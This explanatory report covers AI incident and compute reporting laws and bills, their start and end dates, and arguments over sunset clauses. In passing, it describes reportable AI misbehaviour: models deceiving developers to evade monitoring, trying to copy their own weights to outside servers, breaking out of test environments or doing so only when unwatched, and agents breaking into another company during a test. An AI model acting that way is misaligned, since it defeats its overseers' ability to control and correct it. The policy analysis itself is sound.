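# How long mandatory AI incident and compute reporting lasts once its first legal term ends

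## How reporting duties work and how they end

A few governments now require, or have proposed requiring, companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems to send them certain information. An incident report is a notice to a public body that a defined harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system has happened. A compute report is a notice that a developer has trained, or plans to train, a model using more than a set amount of computation. An obligation to report is a reporting duty if the law penalizes failure to report.

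Some of these laws and bills have an end date, and people disagree about what should happen when it arrives. Some think the duty should expire unless lawmakers renew it, and others think it should have no end date. A third group would replace mandatory reporting with legal protection for companies that share information voluntarily. The argument is hard to follow unless you know what a reporting duty consists of and the quite different ways it can end.

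### The parts of a reporting duty

California has a compact example on its books. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any "frontier developer", which means anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such a developer must report every "critical safety incident". The act lists four:

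- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results;
- loss of control of a model, again if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon;
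- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the first item does not apply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill with a similar list, would require the developer to report the same theft within 72 hours because it puts no injury condition on theft or loss of control.

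In California, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model.

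California's penalty clause covers only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller companies that train a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if they fail to.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The act allows, but does not require, officials to share them with the legislature, the governor, federal bodies and other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) described this more strongly, reporting that legislators and the governor would see the contents, possibly with trade secrets redacted. Every year from January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary of the reports.

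### Compute reports and the meaning of 10^26

10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. An "operation" is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and training a model takes an enormous number of them. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation per second without a break, they would need about 400 million years to do 10^26.

The figure is a total number of operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly gives the unit as operations "per second". A compute threshold is a total above which a legal duty applies. CSIS traces the thresholds in American state bills to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023.

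That order also required the Secretary of Commerce to propose compute reporting rules for American cloud computing companies, which rent out the machines that developers train on (Federal Register, 2023). A provider would have to report to the Commerce Department whenever a foreign customer used its machines to train a large model that could be used in malicious cyber activity. At a minimum, the report would give the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

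Until the Secretary set a better test, a model was covered if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster, in a single data center, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that maximum would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the same job would take about 29 days.

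Crossing the threshold is part of the reportable event under the cloud rule, but in SB 53 the same number only determines who owes incident reports. A developer can cross it gradually under SB 53, because the California Legislature counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications along with the original training run.

### The ways a duty ends

A reporting rule can end in at least five ways, which differ in who has to act.

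| How the duty ends | For it to continue | For it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry under a sunset clause | The legislature must pass a renewal before the date | Nobody need act |
| Expiry of the wider statute or emergency power beneath it | Whoever controls that statute or power must renew it | Nobody need act |
| Revocation | Nobody need act | The authority that made the duty must withdraw it |
| Non-enforcement | The enforcing office must stay willing to bring cases | Nobody need act; the office just brings no cases |
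| Displacement by another law | Nobody need act | A higher legislature, usually, must pass the displacing law |

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The period up to that date is the law's fixed term. In the U.S. Congress, a renewal ordinarily needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, so those who want a reporting duty to continue must find the votes to renew it. Without a sunset clause, those who want the duty to end must find the votes to repeal it. If a renewal comes late, there is a lapse, a period after the old law has expired and before the new one begins.

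The expiry of an underlying power is easier to miss because the duty's own text may contain no date. The White House (2023) told Congress that it had issued Order 14110 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as a further step in an existing national emergency. The planned cloud reports relied on that power. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it continues. A compute report based on that power therefore depends on a yearly decision about an emergency much broader than AI.

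The White House (2025) notified Congress that another executive order had revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after its signing. The emergency's anniversary therefore did not matter. Revocation means that the authority that created a duty ends it, whatever its term, and a president can revoke an executive order with one signature. Order 14409, from June 2026, takes a different approach to advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as expanding voluntary oversight without establishing formal licensing.

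Non-enforcement does not change the text of the law. Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the duty would become optional in practice if that office decided not to bring cases. This is the least visible way for a reporting duty to end, and the easiest to undo, because the next attorney general could start bringing cases without any new law.

A reporting duty can also fail to start. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires certain companies to report cyberattacks. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). There is little to enforce until the government provides one.

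Displacement usually comes from a higher level of government. In the United States it mostly takes the form of preemption, the rule by which a federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on the same matter. California's SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 among its targets, along with laws in New York and Illinois. The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that it was waiting in a House committee for a possible November hearing.

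A law that displaces an existing reporting duty need not leave a gap if it imposes an equivalent one. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that nothing in the bill ties its preemption of state law to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal reporting rules but left the preemption in place, no federal or state reporting duty would be in force.

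The California Legislature also wrote a gentler version into SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, rule or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will comply by meeting the federal standards. If those standards later weaken or disappear, the office must withdraw the designation, and the developer must report to California again without any new vote by the legislature.

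### What exactly has the end date?

A law can set an end date for the duty to report, the legal protection for those who report, or the funding of the body that receives the reports. These provisions are often in separate clauses or separate laws, and they can end at different times.

Legal protection means a rule that shields those who share information from resulting lawsuits, penalties or public disclosure. It can exist without a duty to report. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gave September 30, 2026 as the date those protections would expire unless extended again. The government's technical system for exchanging the information might well survive such an expiry, because officials had begun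 building it under other legal powers. Companies could then still use it to share data, but with less legal protection.

The provisions of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would end at different times. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined incident reporting by AI developers with a three-year preemption clause. Roll Call reported that it would also extend the cyber-sharing protections through fiscal year 2035, so the three-year limit does not apply to the whole draft.

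The consequences depend on whether the duty to report, the legal protection for reports, or the funding for the office that receives them expires first. If the protection ends first, a company must still report, and its report may be used as evidence against it in court. If the duty ends first, the company can report safely but does not have to. If the funding ends first, reports keep arriving, but the office has no staff to read them.

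Funding tends to get the least attention of the three. SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster takes effect only if the state appropriates money for it. The reporting chapter has no such condition, so incident reports are due even if there is no money for staff to review them. On the federal side, *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act because it would create a new office to receive reports and appropriate nothing for it. That criticism is slightly too strong, since the bill would let the office charge large developers a fee, though only to cover the cost of registering them.

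The body that receives the reports can also be shut down. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and rests on a statute, with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which rested on an executive order. The transportation board has lasted about sixty years, while the cyber board lasted three before a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. Two cases don't prove much about how long such bodies last in general.

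### Participation and coverage

Judging whether reporting fell after a duty ended requires distinguishing participation from coverage. Participation is how many of the bodies that could report do so, and how fully. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity or events that the reports account for.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten developers could report and that 40 reportable incidents happen in a year. The government receives 20 reports on 20 different incidents from eight of the developers, so participation is 80% and coverage is one half. The next year it receives ten reports. This could mean that only 20 incidents happened, so coverage is still one half and things have become safer, or that 40 happened again, so coverage has dropped to a quarter and the government knows less than it did.

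The two measures can also move separately. If one of the ten developers is responsible for 30 of the 40 incidents and stops reporting, participation could still be 90 percent, while coverage would be at most 25 percent. This is a serious possibility in an industry with only a few large developers. Every developer might also keep filing but leave out embarrassing incidents, which would lower coverage without changing participation.

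A further complication with AI is that the developer may not know an incident has happened. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer breaks no rule by not reporting an incident it hasn't discovered. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes two ways a developer's training could end reports of models breaking out of their test environments: the models might stop trying, or they might try only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reports in either case and couldn't tell from the drop which had happened.

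Telling these explanations apart requires an estimate of the total that does not come from the reports themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government moved from voluntary sharing to a mandate under CIRCIA because it wanted a more complete view of cyberattacks across the country, but a mandate does not supply that estimate. A cloud company's records could serve as a check on what developers disclose in compute reports. The checks on incident reports are weaker, mostly tips from employees and the public, which SB 53 allows.

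California's yearly summaries will be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of official reports, schedules them from 2027 and lists the end date as "N/A". Each will cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office must review what developers send but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so the total could rise just because the office hired more reviewers. Because the information is anonymized, an outside reader may not be able to tell whether five developers reported or one developer reported five times.

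## AI reporting laws and bills, and how long each lasts

As of December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The U.S. Congress has not passed one, but its members have drafted at least four proposals since September 2025 that would require developers to report. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, has no three-year term as introduced, although press accounts have linked it to one. That term came from an earlier draft, where it applied to something other than reporting.

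### The state laws

SB 53 took effect in California on January 1, 2026. Besides the 15-day incident reports, it requires large frontier developers to summarize any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the company's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code. Developers must send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

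The California Legislature set no expiry date for either duty. It did provide for a yearly review in which the state's Department of Technology recommends whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers. Those recommendations affect the reporting duties only if the legislature acts on them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of discovering it, compared with 15 days in California. Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq, gives the start date as January 1, 2027.

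The Future of Privacy Forum noted that Illinois passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before two members of Congress released the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. No expiry date is known for the New York or Illinois law.

### The European Union's three duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the only one of these laws that requires a compute report. A company must notify the European Commission when one of its general-purpose models meets the Act's test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of the company learning that it will, so a company planning a very large training run may have to give notice before the run ends.

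Companies with models of this kind must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days. Both duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026.

A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if somebody has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters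 Into Force*. The incident duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too.

None of the three duties has an end date. The Act requires the Commission to review the whole regulation and report by August 2029, and every four years after that. Unlike a sunset clause, the review requirement doesn't end the reporting duties by default, so they continue even if the Commission's report is late or the European Parliament and the member states ignore it.

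### The June draft in Congress

The main federal effort began on June 4, 2026, when Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, without formally introducing it. The draft would have required developers to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

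Three years was the figure that drew attention, beginning with the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It is easy to assume that the reporting duty would have ended then too. But in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the discussion draft, Trahan's office attaches the three-year sunset only to the clause preempting state laws on AI model development. The entry on incident reporting has no end date. (A summary can leave out a clause, so this is weaker evidence than the full wording of the draft would be.)

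The draft also extended the cyber-sharing law to 2035, authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, and directed state workforce boards to take AI forecasts into account for five years. The sponsors evidently set the term of each clause separately. If the preemption clause had expired on schedule while federal reporting continued, states could have resumed enforcing their own reporting laws alongside the federal one.

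### What changed in the July bill

The draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena, so its authors split it up. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft.

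The sponsors cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, instead of CAISI. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

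The July bill also changed what counts as an incident. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the text of the June draft, listed unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control, and "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that last item might have covered every case of a user talking a chatbot past its safety filters. The July bill drops it and adds two narrower events, actual harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its own developer. Developers would probably have to report fewer kinds of incident than under the draft, but much faster.

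In July, the sponsors also removed June's requirement that a frontier developer have more than $50 million in annual revenue. A start-up with no sales would therefore have to report incidents if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that fails to report could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. California's fine, by contrast, applies only to large developers.

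The July bill also includes quarterly reports much like California's. Trahan's office did not list such reports in its summary of the June draft. A "large" developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to a different schedule. The bill defines a "large" developer as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The June draft used only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year. The new test would cover a company that spends heavily for years before it sells much.

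The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to set up the system for receiving reports. The preemption clause has no such delay, so states might have to stop enforcing their own incident reporting rules up to six months before the federal system was ready.

### Does the FRONTIER Act expire after three years?

The bill as introduced has no sunset clause, so neither its reporting duties in section 4 nor its preemption of state law in section 9 has an end date. The Under Secretary would report to Congress on incidents every year, starting by January 1, 2028, with no stated limit.

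Only the bill's emergency orders would expire. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. So the sponsors were familiar with expiry clauses, but used them only where the government would be stopping a company's work, not where a company would only be sending information.

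Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia had criticized a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act". "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The preemption in the introduced bill would last until Congress repealed it, though it is narrower than in the June version, covering only risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Fiefia's objection to the length therefore applies more strongly to the introduced bill than to the version he described.

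The confusion probably comes from the June draft. Saxena, writing in September about the whole package, said that "Title I" would preempt state laws for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. The June draft has a Title I, while the FRONTIER Act has only numbered sections. Obernolte was also talking then about recombining the separate bills for a floor vote in December, which might have restored the three-year clause. In either version, the three-year term applied to the limit on states.

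### From the July bill to the November rewrite

H.R. 9925 began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of the sponsors, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed for quick action after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July test. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted the committee to add language on containing AI systems and vote on the bill in September. By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. Eleven other bills from the package had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor.

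Then the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers starting in January. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make the federal law a floor, overriding only state laws that protect the public less. As of November 29 she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

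The new version would also widen incident reporting and add new audits and disclosure rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build further AI models largely without people. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Without the bill text, nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the revised reporting duties have an end date.

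### Two other federal proposals

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a House bill that deals only with reporting, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about reportable activity, and less time if the activity presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, again with each day counting as a separate violation. The bill has no sunset clause.

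Its list of reportable activity is much longer than the FRONTIER Act's, and some of it involves no incident. For example, a developer would have to report that a model had become capable of materially speeding up serious cyberattacks, even if nobody had used it that way. Developers would also have to report near misses in which only luck or somebody else's actions prevented the harm. Suppose a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server and failed only because the server was offline. The developer would probably have to report the attempt if it could have posed a serious risk to the public.

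Moran also gives legal protection to developers that must report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. There are exceptions for enforcing the reporting law itself and for responding to a danger. Someone harmed could still sue using facts learned independently of the report. These protections have no end date either, so no scheduled expiry would leave companies having to report without them.

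The duty's start date is less certain than its end date. The bill sets no compute threshold itself. It gives the Secretary 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, and nobody would have to report until that decision is made. A late rule could delay the duty for years, as happened with CIRCIA's cyber reporting.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide information on request, and could not release a model unless they complied. This is closer to an inspection than to an incident report. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill appears to be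 the only federal proposal here that limits how long the duty to provide information itself lasts.

### What happens in January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Sponsors can introduce the same text again, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee. The deadline applies to the FRONTIER Act, Moran's bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and the eleven bills that cleared the Science Committee. It does not affect the June draft, which has no formal status.

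Control of the FRONTIER Act's committee will also change. Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace the Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). That probably helps Trahan's version more than Obernolte's. Moran now co-chairs a cross-party AI safety caucus that plans to help write and advance bills. But President Trump can still veto whatever passes, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

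### The end dates side by side

The table leaves out Illinois. "None" means that the law or bill sets no date on which the reporting duty ends.

| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | January 1, 2026 | None |
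| California SB 53 | Assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months by default | Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 | None known |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Systemic-risk test, presumed met above 10^25 operations | Two weeks | European Commission | August 2, 2025 | None |
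| EU AI Act, largest models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | August 2, 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 or 2 in the gravest cases | National authorities | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | CAISI | Never introduced as one bill | None in the official summary; preemption ends after three years |
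| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Under Secretary of Commerce; for the 24-hour notice, law enforcement | Not enacted | None |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months by default | Under Secretary of Commerce | Not enacted | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous behavior, capability or near miss | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | Not enacted | None |
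| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Government request | On request | Department of Energy | Not enacted | Apparently seven years |

No reporting duty already in law has a known end date, and the reporting rules planned under President Biden's 2023 order ended by revocation. So nobody has yet seen whether an AI developer will keep reporting after such a duty expires on schedule.

If Congress passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill early in 2027, its program would run until about 2034. The June draft's preemption clause would expire sooner, around 2030. States could then legislate, but the expiry would not release any company from reporting.

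The state duties are more likely to end early through a new federal law than through a sunset clause. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace state incident reporting as soon as it became law. Under Trahan's November version, California's and New York's duties would continue wherever they protect the public more than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that the published summary does not specify who would decide that.

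## The case for a fixed term

No AI reporting duty now in law has a known end date, but some legal scholars, technology writers and members of Congress think such laws should have one. They argue that legislators are writing rules for a technology they don't yet understand, and that the reports will give them some of the information they lack. But legislatures rarely revisit a law that continues by default. A law that expires on a set date forces them to decide again, this time with better information.

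Jacob Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traces the idea of giving laws a fixed term back to the founding of the United States. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would make Congress keep debating whether to have an army and would give opponents a regular chance to alert the public. In the First Congress, James Madison won an end date for a law taxing imports. Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block the law's repeal. Thomas Jefferson believed that every law should expire after 19 years.

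### Writing rules under uncertainty

Gersen's main argument is that when a legislature has a good chance of getting a policy wrong the first time, a second decision made with more information is more likely to be right. If the first decision was probably right, a renewal vote adds little, takes effort, and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law. The case for an end date therefore depends on how unsure the drafters are.

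Lawmakers are plainly unsure about AI. Within seven weeks, the sponsors of the June draft had changed its reporting deadline, list of incidents and test for which developers must report. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect regulating AI well to be unusually difficult, even compared with earlier emerging technologies, partly because experts often misjudge exponential trends. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

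Gersen's second argument is that people tend to overestimate risks that are new, vivid or recent, so a legislature acting just after a frightening event may overreact. An end date lets it respond at once without committing itself permanently. But Gersen also points out that the public may have worried too little before the event, in which case the new law could be about right. His argument therefore supports reviewing the law later, but doesn't show that it is likely to be excessive.

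The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás applies similar reasoning to innovation in Balkinization's *The Innovation State* (2015). She recommends sunset clauses, "sunrise" clauses that delay a law's start, and experimental regulations, which a government tries out for a limited time. She also answers the objection that temporary rules leave businesses unsure what the law will be. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), she argues that some temporary uncertainty may produce more certainty in the long run because the law keeps up with society.

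Ranchordás limits her presumption in favor of experiments to doubt about which rules are best, and excludes doubt about risks to public health or safety. AI reporting involves both kinds of doubt. A legislator may be unsure whether 15 days or 72 hours is the better deadline, and also unsure how likely a model is to help somebody kill thousands of people. Her argument fits the first kind of doubt much better than the second.

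### Learning from the reports

Trahan made the argument about learning in an interview with the editor of Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). She said Congress would work out what permanent regulation needs to look like by "putting in something quickly that will give us data". She also expected to learn how much rulemaking power the government would need to keep up with the technology.

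Gersen compares this to venture capital. Investors in a risky start-up often pay in stages and can stop paying, so the founders have to show results before each payment. He concedes that investors can usually set clearer milestones in advance than legislators can.

He also thinks that a scheduled renewal makes companies more honest. Companies often know things that legislators don't and have reasons to hide them. If both sides know they will meet again in three years, legislators can punish a company that misled them the first time.

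With a reporting duty, though, this could have the opposite effect, because developers supply much of the evidence on which renewal depends. A developer that wants the duty to expire could send reports that satisfy the law but contain little useful information, and legislators might then conclude that the reports weren't worth having. Gersen's mechanism requires someone who can catch the omission. The June draft did provide for outside auditors and whistleblower protection, which would help.

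### Why not just repeal a bad law?

Supporters of fixed terms argue that a legislature can amend or repeal a law whenever it likes but usually doesn't get round to it. Trahan's example is Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. She told Hendrix that Congress had never had to evaluate seriously whether the law was working, and called the draft's three-year sunset a "forcing function" to prevent a repeat. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) likewise says the sunset would force Congress to stay engaged.

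An article in Lawfare on AI statutes argues that a sunset clause "flips the burden of proof", since renewal must be justified with evidence. The Wall Street Journal's *Recipe for a Regulatory Spring Cleaning* (2024), an opinion piece praising Idaho's reviews of its regulations, recommends that governments make agencies justify the rules they would keep instead of asking which ones they would drop.

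Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, would put a fixed term on every new technology law. In Technology Liberation Front's *On Fast Firms, Slow Regulators, Antitrust & the Digital Economy* (2012), he proposed that each should expire 18 months after enactment. He took the idea from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Legislators could pass a law again if they still thought it sensible. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), he instead asked a House working group for a pause on AI regulation. A pause also allows time to learn, but one that covered reporting rules would produce no reports to learn from.

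Trahan was defending the sunset on preemption, but others found more end dates in the June draft than her office's summary lists. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the transparency rules, the outside audits and everything concerning CAISI would have ended after three years. Roll Call also reported that CAISI's authorities would end then. Since CAISI was to receive the incident reports, the reporting duty would probably have ended too, or developers would have had nobody to report to.

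The sponsors said little in favor of those other end dates. Their joint op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), called for a framework "durable enough to survive changes in Congress" and did not mention the three-year terms. The Cato Institute saw a conflict here, because Congress would be building a large oversight system that could unwind soon after it started working.

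Whether a deadline forces anyone to act also depends on who would object to the law lapsing. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* presents a model in which renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law that would otherwise apply, not on the temporary policy itself. If preemption expired, states could regulate AI development again, and companies that dislike fifty sets of rules would press Congress to act. If a federal reporting duty expired and no state duty replaced it, companies would no longer have to report, which would suit those that dislike reporting. A sunset on preemption therefore gives leverage to people who want strong federal rules, while a sunset on reporting gives it to their opponents. If both expired on the same day, as in the Cato Institute's reading of the draft, each side would have something to lose.

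### Getting a bill through Congress

There is also the political argument that a temporary law can pass where a permanent one can't. Madison predicted at the Constitutional Convention that legislatures would put time limits on laws in doubtful cases, so that they would need renewal instead of repeal.

Gersen's arithmetic for the value of a law also applies to its burden. Suppose complying with a reporting law costs a company *v* every year, and the company gives each year 90 percent of the weight of the year before. A permanent law then costs it *v*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*v*. A three-year law costs *v* + 0.9*v* + 0.81*v*, or 2.71*v*. The company therefore has only about a quarter as much reason to fight the three-year law, as long as it doesn't expect a renewal.

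This leaves supporters with more work later. Suppose it takes 100 units of political effort to pass a permanent law, but only 70 to pass a three-year law and another 70 to renew it. (These numbers are invented too.) At the same discount rate, the second 70 counts as 51 today, for a total of 121. But supporters may put less effort into defending the law in the meantime, because opponents can just wait for it to expire. Gersen therefore finds that neither kind of law clearly takes less effort overall. A fixed term does reliably move some of the effort to a future legislature, whose members may not share the sponsors' views.

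The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) read the June draft as a compromise on how much state law to preempt and for how long. Trahan told Hendrix that the sunset would help correct any mistakes in how the draft divided power between the states and the federal government.

It does not seem to have won over many critics. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". Hendrix noted that the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy had rejected the draft as a basis for dialogue.

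All six members who had backed the draft introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That bill has no three-year terms, so these six evidently didn't require them to support a bill. But it also preempts less state law, which may have affected their support.

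A temporary law might have some lasting effect even if Congress lets it expire. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) describe temporary law as a kind of nudge, comparable to default rules that steer people toward better choices without forcing them. A developer that has hired staff to investigate and report incidents might keep them after the duty ends.

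### How much would legislators know after three years?

A three-year term would produce less than three years of reports, because it starts when the bill becomes law and the government needs time to write rules and set up a system before any reports arrive. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for this. A year is also plausible, and the Cato Institute says the audits in the June draft would have begun a year after passage.

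Legislators also have to start discussing renewal well before the law expires, because they need time to hold hearings, draft a bill and pass it through both chambers. If that debate begins six to twelve months before expiry, and officials need three months to check and summarize the reports, the evidence covers the length of the term minus the set-up time, the time for debate and those three months.

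Trahan expected a bill passed in late 2026 to reach its sunset in December 2029. With a slow start and an early debate, reports would begin in December 2027 and the debate in December 2028. Legislators would have summaries of reports up to September 2028, or nine months of data. With a quick start and a late debate, they would have reports from June 2027 to March 2029, or 21 months.

| Term | Slow start (12 months), early debate (12 months before expiry) | Quick start (6 months), late debate (6 months before expiry) |
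|---|---|---|
| 18 months | None | 3 months |
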